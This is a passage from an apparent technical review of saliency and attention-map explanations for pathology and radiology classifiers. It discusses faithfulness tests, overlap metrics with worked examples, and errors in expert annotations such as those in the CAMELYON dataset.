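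The meaning of a map also depends on the task. A classification map shows evidence for or against a class. In regression, evidence makes sense only relative to a reference value, so for the DNA-repair score the researchers trained the models to predict the distance from 42, the clinical cutoff. For survival, they say it is unclear how an attention map relates to the predicted risk.

On each slide, the researchers ranked the six methods and a random map by SRG, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Across all settings, Single had an average rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and IG 2.8, while attention, gradient × input and squared gradients averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. The gap between these two groups was large in nearly every setting, and differences within each group were mostly modest. The random map fell in the weaker group. They conclude that attention maps were unfaithful to the model in almost all cases.

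The ranking depended on the aggregation model but hardly on the patch encoder. Single was best for attention pooling and Mamba, and LRP was best for transformers. For a transformer predicting survival in kidney cancer, LRP had an average rank of 1.4, compared with 2.3 for Single. This may be because Single shows the model each patch alone, so it misses any effect that depends on other patches.

Single's success with attention pooling and a linear final layer is partly due to arithmetic. In such a model, the slide's score is a weighted average of the single-patch scores, and removing the highest value from an average can never raise it. The result is still fair, because the map does give a safe order for removing patches. But it is little evidence of how Single performs with other designs, and Single's good results with Mamba models are stronger evidence for the method.

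The research group had adapted LRP to MIL in an earlier paper, yet a simpler method that they didn't invent performed slightly better. This makes it less likely that they tuned the comparison in favour of their own work.

Two of the 60 settings were exceptions, and both involved detecting tumour in the lymph node slides of CAMELYON16. In these settings, one using attention pooling and the other Mamba, attention maps were not significantly different from IG in faithfulness. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the task, on which the models were almost perfect. Perhaps a model that only has to find tumour gives most of its weight to tumour patches, so the heavily weighted patches are largely the ones its prediction depends on. An attention map from a metastasis detector therefore deserves somewhat more trust than one from a survival model.

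Attention maps can also look convincing where they fail the test. In an example from the DNA-repair task, attention highlighted much the same structures as LRP and Single but, unlike LRP, it did not distinguish tissue that counted against a high score from tissue that hardly mattered. In the kidney cancer example, attention highlighted considerably different structures from LRP and Single.

The better methods also have limitations. Single ranks patches but usually has no zero point, so it can't separate evidence against the prediction from irrelevant tissue. LRP can, but it needs special rules for each type of layer. IG is easier to set up because standard software includes it. All of these methods score patches one by one, and none explicitly shows when two patches matter only in combination.

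### Inside the patch

These maps give each patch a single value. They explain the aggregation model and the final layer but not the encoder, so they can't show which cells in a highlighted patch mattered.

In an older study of rat livers, *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023) looked inside the patches. They trained a MIL model to detect necrosis, or dead tissue, in slides from drug safety studies. The model used max pooling, which gives each slide the score of its highest-scoring patch. This follows the original definition of MIL, where a slide is positive if at least one patch is. A ResNet-50 with additional layers scored the patches, and the model reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

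To explain a patch's score, they multiplied activations by gradients in every fifth convolutional layer, enlarged the ten resulting maps to the size of the patch and added them up. The maps from early layers supply fine detail that a last-layer map lacks. Then they compared the maps with pathologists' outlines, which the MIL model had never used.

The maps tended to follow the border between healthy and necrotic tissue. Even the top 5% of pixels alone touched the annotated necrosis in more than 90% of patches. But on average only 40–50% of the highlighted area was inside the annotated outlines, and this share hardly changed with the cutoff. Bertolini and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to recognise a change in the tissue and did not behave exactly like a human annotator. Recognising this change would have been enough for the model's task, because such changes occurred mainly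 on positive slides and the training never required it to highlight the whole lesion.

If they are right, about half of the highlighted area fell outside the annotation because the model used the edge of the lesion and highlighted tissue on both sides of it. The example images support this better than the percentage does, because a random map would also have 40–50% of its area inside the outlines if necrosis covered 40–50% of the average patch. The researchers also did not cover the border to see whether the model's score fell.

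They checked whether the maps were stable by shifting the grid of patches by a quarter of a patch and comparing the maps where old and new patches overlapped. The highlighted areas typically had an intersection over union of 0.4 to 0.5. Some disagreement is inevitable because each map ranks pixels only against others in the same patch. The same tissue can therefore be highlighted in one patch and not in the next, depending on what else the patch contains.

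### Arrangement on the slide

Plain attention pooling doesn't use the positions of patches, so shuffling them would leave the slide's score and each patch's weight unchanged. A model that pools this way can recognise the edge of a tumour only from what is visible within a single patch. A heatmap can suggest otherwise because it puts every patch back in its place on the slide, where red patches may cluster along the edge.

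Transformers and other "context-aware" designs can use patch positions but may not learn to. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) kept every patch's features but shuffled the patches' coordinates. On breast cancer slides, this barely changed the AUC of several MIL models, including a transformer.

They also built an artificial test from images of handwritten digits. In one version, the label depended on whether the digit 9 was present, and both attention pooling and the transformer scored an AUC above 0.99. In the other, every set contained the same digits and the label depended on whether five of them formed a compact group. Attention pooling ignores position, so it could do no better than chance and scored 0.505. The transformer did little better, at 0.532.

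Li and Su argue that a model easily learns the mix of tissue types on a slide, which soon lowers the training error and leaves little error from which to learn how the tissue is arranged. Their model first learns the mix, freezes that part, and then trains a second part on the remaining errors. It scored 0.987 on the grouped digits, compared with 0.684 when both parts were trained together.

The evidence from real slides is less clear. Li and Su chose breast cancer because its subtypes differ in how the cells grow, for example in single-file strands. But their patches, 256 pixels or about 0.13 mm wide at ×20, are large enough to show a short strand. Shuffling the patches leaves the pattern within each one intact, so a model could ignore the coordinates and still use the growth pattern.

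This narrows one of the four readings of an off-target map. A model that ignores spatial arrangement can use a reaction in the tissue around a metastasis as a sign of disease, but only because such tissue is present somewhere on the slide. It can't take into account that the tissue lies next to the tumour, even if the heatmap makes it look that way.

### Do attended patches differ from normal tissue?

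Hashimoto and colleagues asked whether there is anything unusual about the tissue that attention maps highlight. They trained an attention-pooling model on CAMELYON16 slides from one medical centre, using only normal slides and slides with large metastases. They counted a patch as highly attended if its attention score was above the 95th percentile for patches from a separate set of normal slides.

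For each highly attended patch, they found the three most similar patches in a reference set of normal tissue, took the most central of the three, and tested whether its features differed from those of the attended patch by more than noise would explain. An ordinary significance test would be invalid because the same data had determined which patches to compare. In simulations with a very strict attention threshold, the ordinary test produced far too many false positives. The researchers therefore used selective inference, which calculates the p-value conditional on the selection that was made.

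On nine tumour slides, 57.0% of the 1,962 attended patches differed significantly from their normal counterparts. On 30 normal slides, 3.7% of the 297 attended patches did, close to the 5% expected by chance. So more than 800 attended patches on the tumour slides did not differ significantly from similar normal tissue. In one example, the model gave high attention to a whole region at the side of the slide, and the test found no significant difference there.

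Some of those patches may still contain tumour that the test was too weak to detect. The model was also clearly sensitive to tumour, since it selected about 218 patches per tumour slide and only about 10 per normal slide. A significant result doesn't identify the cause of the difference, which could be a fold or an unusual stain. The test also doesn't show whether the patch raised the tumour score, so it can't replace patch flipping.

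### Training a model to select its evidence

Jung and colleagues instead made the selection of evidence part of the training in ReaMIL. An added component gives each patch a value between 0 and 1, and these values split the slide into a "keep" version and a "drop" version. Training rewards the model when the kept patches alone give high confidence in the correct label and the dropped ones give little. It also penalises large or scattered selections.

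On slides of two types of lung cancer, the model needed an average of 8.2 of roughly 6,000 patches (about 0.14%) to reach 90% confidence in the correct label. Its AUC was 0.983, compared with 0.969 for the same transformer without the added component. When the researchers removed any one of three parts of the objective (the reward for sufficient evidence, the penalty on the dropped patches, or the penalty on scattering), the model kept more than 80% of each slide.

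These maps are better evidence of what the prediction depends on, because training made it depend on the selected patches. However, they describe the retrained model and can't explain an existing classifier. They also look tidy partly because of the penalty on scattered selections. A few patches can be enough for a diagnosis without covering much of the tumour. If the tumour fills 1,000 patches and the model selects eight of them, every highlighted patch lies inside the outline, but the intersection over union is only 0.8%.

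## Measuring agreement with expert annotation

Researchers usually use a single number to report how well a saliency map agrees with an expert's outline. There are several measures, and the same map can score well on one and badly on another. Each measure also has a chance level, the score that a map unrelated to the lesion would get, and a map's score is hard to interpret without it.

### Four measures on one patch

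In the lymph-node patch, the pathologist's outline covers 10 of the 49 grid cells. Suppose the 10 highest-scoring cells of the Grad-CAM map count as highlighted, and 4 of them lie inside the outline.

If $H$ is the set of highlighted cells and $A$ the set of annotated ones, their intersection over union (IoU) is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap A|}{|H\cup A|}=\frac{4}{10+10-4}=0.25$$

An IoU of 1 means the regions coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap. Ten cells picked at random would share about two with the outline, for an IoU of about 0.11, so the map overlaps the lesion more than expected by chance. But about one random pick in ten would share four or more cells with the outline, so a single patch is weak evidence of agreement.

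Some papers report the Dice score instead, which follows directly from the IoU and is always at least as high:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|H\cap A|}{|H|+|A|}=\frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}=0.40$$

The pointing game ignores everything except the map's highest point. If the peak lies inside the annotation, the image counts as a hit, and over many images

$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{number of images with the peak inside the annotation}}{\text{number of images}}$$

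The peak of this map lies outside the outline, so the patch counts as a miss. A peak placed at random would fall inside the outline 10/49 = 20.4% of the time.

A third measure is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the annotation. With $L_i$ as the map's value in cell $i$,

$$q=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}L_i}{\sum_{i}L_i}$$

If the whole score is split almost equally among the ten highlighted cells, the four inside the outline hold about 40% of it. A map with the same value everywhere would have 20.4% inside the outline.

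Enrichment divides this share by the fraction of the patch that the annotation covers:

$$\text{enrichment}=\frac{q}{|A|/49}=\frac{0.40}{0.204}\approx 2$$

A flat map has an enrichment of 1. The highest possible value for this lesion is 49/10 = 4.9, reached when the whole score lies inside the outline.

This map is off-target by both criteria, since its peak and 60% of its score lie outside the outline. Yet the lesion contains about twice as much of the score as its size would predict. A reader told only that the map was off-target might wrongly conclude that it did not highlight the lesion.

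*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of eight annotated image datasets for testing saliency methods. It uses IoU and the pointing game to measure "alignment", which is close to plausibility, and measures faithfulness separately. None of the four agreement measures involves rerunning the classifier on a changed image, so even a perfect result can't show that the classifier used the lesion.

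### Threshold, lesion size and number of lesions

Computing IoU requires classing each cell as highlighted or unhighlighted, but a saliency map has continuous values. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the choice can change the result considerably. The table shows what could happen to the lymph-node map's IoU as the threshold falls and more cells count as highlighted.

| Highlighted cells | Of these, inside the outline | IoU | IoU with the overlap expected by chance |
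|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 49 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every row uses the same map, so researchers who try several thresholds on their test images and report the best result will overstate the agreement. Highlighting the entire patch gives an IoU of 0.20, close to the 0.25 for ten cells, even though it locates nothing.

Lesion size affects the IoU just as much. If a metastasis covers two grid cells and the ten highlighted cells include both, the IoU is only 2/10 = 0.20, even though the map covers the whole lesion. If a tumour covers 30 cells and all ten highlighted cells lie inside it, the IoU is higher, at 10/30 = 0.33, even though the map doesn't cover two thirds of the tumour.

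Large lesions also have higher hit rates by chance. A random peak would hit the two-cell metastasis 4% of the time and the 30-cell tumour 61% of the time. This is one reason to be careful with the 7% hit rate that Akter and colleagues found for pituitary tumours on brain MRI. If those tumours covered 2% of the image, 7% would be poor but still more than three times chance.

Enrichment corrects for lesion size but has its own bias, because its maximum is higher for smaller lesions. It can reach 24.5 for the two-cell metastasis but only 1.6 for the 30-cell tumour. An average over many lesions therefore partly reflects their sizes, whichever measure the researchers use.

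When an image contains several lesions, maps that make opposite mistakes can have the same IoU. Suppose a patch contains two metastases of five cells each, in opposite corners. A map that highlights exactly one metastasis and misses the other has an IoU of 5/10 = 0.5. A map that covers both with a single band of 20 cells, ten of them healthy tissue, also has an IoU of 10/20 = 0.5. The pointing game would count the first map as a hit despite the missed metastasis, because it checks only the map's peak.

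Hit rates also depend on what counts as a hit. In Jaheen's mammography study, any peak within 5 mm of the cancer counted. For a round cancer 10 mm across, this margin makes the target area four times as large, so the study's hit rate isn't comparable with one that counts only peaks inside the outline.

### What radiologists achieve

Two experts rarely draw the same outline, so the IoU between their outlines is a fairer standard for a saliency map than an IoU of 1.

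CheXlocalize, published in 2022, was the first large comparison of saliency maps with radiologists. Its preprint tested Grad-CAM on 668 chest radiographs. The classifier combined 30 convolutional networks trained on CheXpert, a large public collection. The researchers made a separate map for each of ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which gave a human IoU and hit rate.

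Grad-CAM had a lower IoU than the radiologists for nine of the ten findings. It also had a lower hit rate for nine, with a different exception. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 0.027 and a hit rate of 0.215, compared with about 0.42 and 0.86 for the radiologists. Grad-CAM did best on an enlarged heart, where its hit rate was 0.903 and the radiologists' was 0.971, but its mean IoU was still much lower than theirs, at 0.275 compared with 0.712.

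The radiologists' mean IoU of 0.712 was their highest for any finding. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, their mean was 0.122. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, at 0.145, although the difference was not statistically significant. Without the radiologists' score for comparison, 0.145 would look like a failure.

Atelectasis also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Grad-CAM matched the radiologists on IoU, but its hit rate was 59% lower than theirs. For consolidation, where fluid or cells fill part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 41% lower than the radiologists', but its hit rate was not significantly different from theirs (0.624 versus 0.513). The researchers recommend reporting both measures.

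The human hit rate is also an imperfect standard. The radiologists knew which findings were present and had instructions for choosing a representative point. For an enlarged heart, this was the centre of the heart, which is easy to locate. A Grad-CAM peak is just the highest value in a map and isn't chosen to represent the finding. Some findings were also rare, and the radiologists' perfect hit rate for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) comes from at most 11 radiographs.

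Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred in several places. When there were several lesions, it often highlighted one large area covering all of them, like the 20-cell band in the example above. The radiologists' overlap also fell for small and multiple findings, but not for complicated shapes. The highlighted areas often crossed clear anatomical borders. The researchers suspect this happened because the software enlarged maps of 14 × 14 values to about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels.

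They also found that overlap tended to be higher when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. They suggest that the maps may be safer to use when a positive prediction is confident. But the finding was present in only 1,534 of the 2,365 cases analyzed. The other 831 were apparently false alarms with no outline, so the IoU was zero wherever the map peaked. If the classifier was less confident in its false alarms than in its correct detections, that difference alone would produce some correlation.

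The Grad-CAM hit rates that Chapagai and colleagues reported in 2026 are also well below radiologists'. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because their images and classifiers differ and an overall hit rate depends on which findings it includes; in CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's hit rates ranged from 0.215 to 0.903. Still, neither study gives reason to expect a Grad-CAM peak to be as reliable as a radiologist's mark.

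### Comparing methods on prostate biopsies

Recent studies of microscope images have no comparable human benchmark, but some can still answer a narrower question. *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues, 2025) examines which of several fast methods could replace occlusion in explaining a prostate cancer classifier. Occlusion took about 27 minutes for one slide, and HiResCAM took just over two minutes.

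One study tested CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and occlusion on 87 biopsies from 10 patients. Pathologists had outlined the cancer in the 37 biopsies that contained it. The study measured the share of each map's score that fell inside these outlines, at several cutoffs. Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM had clearly higher shares than CAM, LRP and occlusion.

A measure used in an earlier study of the classifier was considered, but it can penalise a map for leaving out healthy tissue inside an annotated outline. The share of the highlighted area that lies inside the annotation doesn't have this problem, because a map that marks only a few telltale glands can still score 100%.

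Because all the methods explained the same classifier on the same patches, this design can support a ranking of the methods. It is less useful for judging how closely the maps matched the annotations. The patches were only about 0.18 mm wide, so some probably lay entirely inside an outline, where every map scores 100%. The ranking may also not hold for other biopsies, since there were only 10 patients.

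The researchers then compared the fast maps with the occlusion maps, and HiResCAM consistently agreed well with them. They used occlusion as the standard because the earlier study had found that its maps marked patterns pathologists recognise. But in their faithfulness test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels, occlusion did worse than all three CAM methods. A fast map that closely resembles an occlusion map may therefore share some of its errors.

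Finally, a pathologist reviewed the CAM and HiResCAM maps without seeing the occlusion maps. He judged that both methods picked out the known patterns of cancer, but HiResCAM was more sensitive to two of them and produced many more false positives as a result. Krebs and colleagues still chose HiResCAM. Hiding the occlusion maps was a sensible precaution, but the pathologist was the only reviewer and had co-authored the earlier occlusion study.

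### When the average and the examples disagree

A mean IoU is much harder to interpret without a chance level or a comparison between methods. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* (Sebukpor, Odezuligbo and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.85% accuracy for a network that sorts tissue, cell and scan images into 26 classes. The paper shows Grad-CAM maps of a lung cancer and a breast cancer, describes a "close alignment" with known signs of disease, and presents this as compelling evidence that the network learned real disease patterns instead of artefacts.

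The mean IoU between the saliency maps and the experts' lesion masks was 0.08 ± 0.04. Sebukpor and colleagues call this overlap partial but clinically relevant.

An intersection over union (IoU) of 0.08 is hard to interpret without the sizes of the lesions and the highlighted regions, which are not reported with it. If each covers a fifth of the image, 0.08 is below the 0.11 or so expected by chance. But if the lesion covers 2% of the image and the highlighted region covers 20%, the highest possible IoU is 0.10, and a score of 0.08 means that the map covers about four fifths of the lesion.

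It does not support a claim of close alignment in either case. The two examples are probably not typical, because a map that fitted its lesion as precisely as the text describes would have a much higher IoU.

Sebukpor and colleagues also explain good and poor overlap differently. When a map highlights the tumour, they say the network has learned the disease, but they attribute the low average overlap to the coarseness of Grad-CAM. That explanation may be correct, but a network that relies on tissue outside the lesion could produce the same average.

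*Interpretable CRAM‑Enhanced Lightweight Dual‑Branch CNN for Real‑Time Breast Cancer Histopathology* (Ogundokun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher overlap, but its figures are inconsistent. The network classifies breast tissue as benign or malignant. In one part of the paper, the IoU is 0.43 for malignant samples and 0.05 for benign ones. In another, the mean IoU is 0.77 and the hit rate is 95%, on 200 images with outlined tumours. The paper does not explain the difference.

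The first pair of results may describe very few images. The paper doesn't give the number, but the accompanying hit rates are exactly 1 for malignant samples and exactly 0 for benign ones, which is consistent with a single image of each kind. The benign result is also hard to interpret. The paper takes the low overlap as a sign that the network rightly ignored suspicious areas, but a benign sample contains no tumour for an expert to outline.

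The result for 200 images comes from a better design, with a stated threshold (30% of each map's maximum) and a comparison with two simpler networks, whose mean IoUs were 0.68 and 0.64. But the tumour sizes are missing. If a tumour fills 80% of an image, a map that highlights the whole image has an IoU of 0.80.

The Dice scores also don't quite match the IoU scores. An IoU of 0.64 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.78, but the paper reports 0.74 for that network. Averages over many images needn't follow this conversion exactly, but a gap this large would require the overlap to vary far more from image to image than the reported ± 0.05.

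Ogundokun and colleagues report a hit rate of 95%, which means the saliency peak lay outside the tumour in about ten of the 200 images. Yet they write that the network never highlighted a region a pathologist would disagree with.

### Estimating overlap by eye

Asking experts to judge the maps directly avoids the need for outlines. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, did this for a classifier of nine types of blood cell, after measuring how the scores in its Grad-CAM maps were distributed across the images.

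On 3,205 test images from 16 patients, an average of 95.1% of the score lay inside the cell's outline, so the maps mostly avoided the background. But each image is a close-up of one cell. If the cell fills half the image, a flat map already puts 50% of its score inside the outline, and enrichment over a flat map can't exceed 2. The 95.1% average also doesn't measure whether a map highlights the part that identifies the cell.

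In a smaller test that came closer to that question, a senior haematopathologist, a specialist in diseases of the blood, marked features such as granules and chromatin patterns on 100 images. The correlation between these marks and the map's values averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.38 for the volume of cytoplasm in segmented neutrophils to 0.89 for the granules of eosinophils. One person drew all the marks, so nobody knows how well a second expert's would have matched them.

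Three haematopathologists each evaluated 50 different images and their heatmaps by eye. For each image, they imagined the regions they would use for a diagnosis and estimated the IoU of those regions with the heatmap, choosing one of four bands. They put 74.7% of the images in the highest band, above 0.7, and 1.3% in the lowest, below 0.3.

An IoU above 0.7 is a demanding standard. Two regions of ten grid cells each would have to share nine cells, because sharing eight gives only 0.67. In CheXlocalize, radiologists who drew outlines averaged above 0.7 for only one of ten findings. Blood cells have clearer borders than most findings on a chest radiograph, so agreement on them may be higher, but probably no one can tell an IoU of 0.65 from one of 0.75 without drawing anything.

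The raters could also see the heatmap while they decided where they would have looked. A plausible map may have drawn their attention and so raised the apparent agreement. Asking them to mark their regions before seeing the heatmap would have prevented this. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate how well the raters agreed with each other, because no two raters saw the same image. One generous rater could have raised the total considerably.

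The study provides evidence that specialists found most of the maps acceptable, which is a direct test of plausibility. Its overlap bands are better understood as degrees of approval than as measurements of IoU.

Another figure in the paper by Mehmood and colleagues needs correcting or explaining. They report that the heatmap highlighted the wrong place in 1.5% of test images, which would be about 48, but their breakdown of the causes covers 110.

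### Examples chosen by hand

In *EffAtt-LungNet*, Jamil, Awan and colleagues (2026) present selected Grad-CAM maps from a network that classified 7,639 of 7,650 lung tissue images correctly. The maps highlight plausible-looking tissue, but the researchers state that they did not compare the maps with pathologists' annotations or calculate any measure of localisation. They therefore treat the maps as illustrations and don't claim that the highlighted tissue is what a pathologist would use or what the network used.

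The caution is justified, because even random maps will produce convincing examples if there are enough to choose from. In a patch where the lesion covers 10 of 49 grid cells, a random peak hits it 20.4% of the time. Among ten such patches, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{39}{49}\right)^{10}\approx 0.90$$

Among 1,000 patches, there would be about 200 hits, far more than any paper could print.

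Published figures can make saliency maps seem to agree with expert annotation more than they do, even when nobody is being dishonest. A map with one bright spot on a cluster of abnormal cells makes a clearer illustration than one with faint patches scattered over connective tissue, so it is the natural choice for a figure. Descriptions of the maps can add to this impression, because abnormal cells are almost everywhere in a small image taken from the middle of a tumour, and whatever the map highlights will look relevant.

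Selecting the examples at random would remove this bias. Researchers who have outlines could also rank the images by IoU and show one each from near the bottom, middle and top. For a classifier with a mean IoU of 0.08, the middle example would show a map that overlaps little with the outlined tumour, not one that "precisely" highlights it.

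## What the annotation leaves out

Every overlap score treats the expert's outline as the correct answer. In the lymph-node patch, four of the ten highlighted grid cells fall inside the outline, so the IoU is 0.25, and the peak counts as a miss because it falls outside. If a second pathologist finds tumour in three more of the highlighted cells, including the one under the peak, the outline grows from 10 cells to 13 and shares seven with the map. The IoU rises to 7/(10 + 13 − 7) = 0.44 and the miss becomes a hit, although neither the classifier nor its map has changed.

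In the simplest case, the highlighted tissue is tumour that the annotators missed. The classifier's training labels may also follow a different rule from the outline, or the disease may have altered tissue that contains no tumour cells and that the annotators were not asked to mark.

### Errors in a careful set of outlines

A second person checked every outline in CAMELYON, and Litjens and colleagues also reviewed slides on which the best algorithms in their public competition disagreed with the reference standard. They corrected it for 3 of the 1,399 slides, so some of the disagreements were the annotators' mistakes. But this review would have missed any small metastasis that both the algorithms and the annotators overlooked, because there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

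Ling, Lei and colleagues later re-examined the whole collection and found more to correct. They report the work in *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis* (2024) and, in more detail, in *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections* (2025). A mid-level pathologist went through the slides and a senior pathologist checked the results for consistency. Files whose original names contained "tumor" or "normal" were renamed so the names wouldn't influence the reviewers. The team removed 49 slides and kept 1,350.

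| Reason for removal | Slides |
|---|---|
| Changes caused by treatment | 26 |
| Blurred areas | 12 |
| Poor quality | 4 |
| Areas suspicious for cancer | 4 |
| Staining problems | 3 |

Ling and colleagues also report errors in the slide labels and inaccuracies in many of the outlines. In one example, the annotators had missed a region of cancer. The team corrected the outlines and drew new ones for tumour slides that had none. All 479 tumour slides in the cleaned collection have outlines, up from 209.

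Neither paper gives the number of corrected labels or redrawn outlines. In the CAMELYON16 part of the collection, Litjens and colleagues counted 240 slides without metastases and none whose only tumour consisted of isolated tumour cells (single cells or clusters of at most 0.2 mm). The cleaned version of that part has 238 of the first kind and 8 of the second, so at least eight slides must have changed category. The true number could be higher, because a slide that moved from "normal" to "tumour" would cancel out one that moved the other way.

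The later version isn't necessarily right where the two differ, because Litjens and colleagues could check their work against neighbouring sections stained for cytokeratin, which Ling and colleagues do not mention using.

Cleaning the data hardly changed the results of the best models. On CAMELYON17, the larger part of the collection, the top-ranked MIL model with one of the stronger patch encoders had an AUC of 0.950 before cleaning and 0.959 after. The team then put the excluded slides back, first into the training set and then into the test set. In most cases, the extra training slides made little difference, but the extra test slides lowered performance significantly. Label errors may not be the main cause of the drop, since most of these slides showed treatment effects or blur and would be hard to classify even with a correct label. Still, test-set errors matter when researchers measure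 overlap, because they compute it on test images, where a faulty outline directly affects the score.

A cytokeratin stain can often show whether a single suspicious peak lies over tumour. If cells under the peak take up the stain, the classifier has probably found tumour that the annotators missed. Dutch laboratories already use this stain when a pathologist finds no metastasis on the ordinary slide. But the stain is applied to a neighbouring section, so a cluster of one or two cells may appear in one section and not in the other. Litjens and colleagues point out that pathologists can also overlook metastases with this stain.

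### Small lesions and uncertain borders

Even when everyone agrees that a metastasis is present, its border can be uncertain. Ling and colleagues show a slide on which tumour cells merge into histiocytes, a type of immune cell, without a clear line between them. A little imprecision matters much more for small lesions than for large ones. If a round metastasis has radius $r$ and the annotator draws the outline a distance $d$ too far out, the IoU between the outline and the true tumour is

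$$\text{IoU}=\left(\frac{r}{r+d}\right)^2$$

The table gives the result for an outline that is 16 micrometres too wide, the width of one grid cell in the lymph-node patch.

| Diameter of the metastasis | IoU of the outline with the true tumour |
|---|---|
| 0.05 mm (a small cluster) | 0.37 |
| 0.2 mm | 0.74 |
| 2 mm | 0.97 |

A saliency map that covered the 0.05 mm cluster exactly would get a mediocre score of 0.37 against this outline. A slightly blurred map would score higher.

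Classifiers are also less stable near borders. In *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018) rotated a region of lymph node to 32 angles and compared a network's predictions at each. Their network, designed to tolerate rotation, gave steadier predictions than an ordinary one, but its predictions still varied along the edge of the tumour. They expected this because the network divides the tissue into coarse steps. A peak just outside the outline may therefore reflect imprecision in the drawing, the network or the map.

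How much pathologists disagree is harder to establish. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2020) cites an earlier finding that experts looking for metastases can disagree in more than 20% of cases. That figure is about whether tumour is present, and two pathologists who agree that it is can still outline it differently.

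CAMELYON's outlines do not directly measure this second kind of disagreement. In both the original work and the later review, the second reader checked an existing outline instead of drawing a new one, and people tend to accept a line that is already there. The radiologists in CheXlocalize drew their outlines separately, so their overlap could serve as a benchmark for Grad-CAM. Comparing the original CAMELYON outlines with the corrected ones would give a rough estimate for lymph nodes, but it would probably understate the disagreement because the reviewers started from the first version.

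### Labels that follow another rule

A classifier can also use tumour that lies inside the pathologist's outline but has no influence on the label. This happens in PatchCamelyon, a popular set of 327,680 image patches that Veeling and colleagues cut from the CAMELYON16 slides. Each patch is 96 × 96 pixels at ×10, or about 93 micrometres wide. Under the labelling rule in the dataset's documentation, a patch counts as tumour if its central 32 × 32 pixels include at least one pixel of tumour, and tumour elsewhere in the patch does not affect the label.

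The central square is only a ninth of the patch, so a patch could be almost 90% tumour and still be labelled "normal". If a classifier gives that patch a high tumour score and the map highlights the tumour, the map agrees with the pathologist's outline but the prediction counts as wrong. In another patch, a few tumour pixels in the centre may determine the label while the classifier relies on a larger area of tumour near the edge. The map would then highlight tissue that is inside the outline but didn't determine the label.

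Some networks can hardly learn the central rule. A ResNet's averaging step discards position, so the network can only learn whether there is tumour anywhere in the patch, unless its earlier layers have picked up some information about position, for instance from the edges of the image. This works most of the time, because tumour near the edge usually means tumour in the centre too. The exceptions are patches at the border of a metastasis, which are also the patches where the position of the highlighted area matters most.

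PatchCamelyon also inherits any error in the outlines it came from. If the annotators missed a region of tumour, patches from its middle are labelled "normal". Veeling and colleagues may have made this worse by using hard-negative mining, which favours "normal" patches that a model finds difficult. Unmarked tumour should be difficult in this way, so the dataset may contain more of it than a random sample would. They don't report checking for this. Eight of the 73 studies in the review *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes* used PatchCamelyon, so the problem could affect a fair amount of research.

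The labelling rule also makes favourable results about heatmaps harder to interpret. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues used LIME to explain a PatchCamelyon classifier. A search algorithm adjusted the image segments to make LIME's linear model fit the classifier closely and to make the most important segment small and heavily weighted. The final maps, which averaged the best solutions, coincided with experts' outlines, and the researchers took this as a sign of high-quality explanations.

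Only the first of the three goals concerns faithfulness. It is met when the linear model reproduces the classifier's outputs on the covered images, whether or not the map matches the outline. A classifier that had learned the central rule perfectly would ignore tumour near the edge, so in many patches a faithful map would cover only part of the outlined tumour. If the maps cover all of it, the classifier has probably learned to look for tumour anywhere in the patch. That may be more useful to a pathologist, but it is not the rule used to label the patches.

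Other datasets use an even narrower rule to label images. Bándi, Balkenhol and colleagues (2022), in *Domain adaptation strategies for cancer-independent detection of lymph node metastases*, trained a network on CAMELYON patches of 279 × 279 pixels and gave each patch the label of its central pixel. If the edge of a large metastasis runs straight through the patch just beside that pixel, the patch is labelled "normal" even though nearly half of it is tumour. The rule suits their purpose, because they moved the network across the whole slide to map tumour probability and needed an answer for each point. The surrounding pixels provide context, so a saliency map that highlights them does not show that anything has gone wrong.

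Slide labels leave out even more, and most CAMELYON17 slides came with no other annotation. A slide labelled as having a metastasis larger than 2 mm may also contain several smaller ones, and a classifier can use any of them without contradicting the label.

### Disease without tumour cells

In 26 of the 49 slides that Ling and colleagues removed from CAMELYON, treatment had changed the tissue. Chemotherapy or radiotherapy can kill a metastasis and leave dead tissue (necrosis) or a scar (fibrosis). A classifier that highlights the scar has found a real trace of the disease, but an annotator who outlines tumour cells would leave it unmarked. Removing the 49 slides makes CAMELYON a cleaner test of tumour detection, but it also takes out some slides where an off-target map might have been informative.

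Living tumours change their surroundings too. Immune cells gather in and around them, and the stroma, the connective tissue between the cells, can become denser or change texture. The rat-liver classifier that Bertolini and colleagues studied seemed to use such a change, since its maps followed the border between dead and healthy tissue.

Researchers can also investigate such signs without saliency maps. Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish the stroma around invasive breast cancer from the stroma in benign biopsies. The network could then separate cancerous biopsies from benign ones using the stroma alone. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap that peaks in the stroma, because the network could not use the tumour. The strength of this evidence depends on how completely the researchers removed tumour cells from the tissue they counted as stroma.

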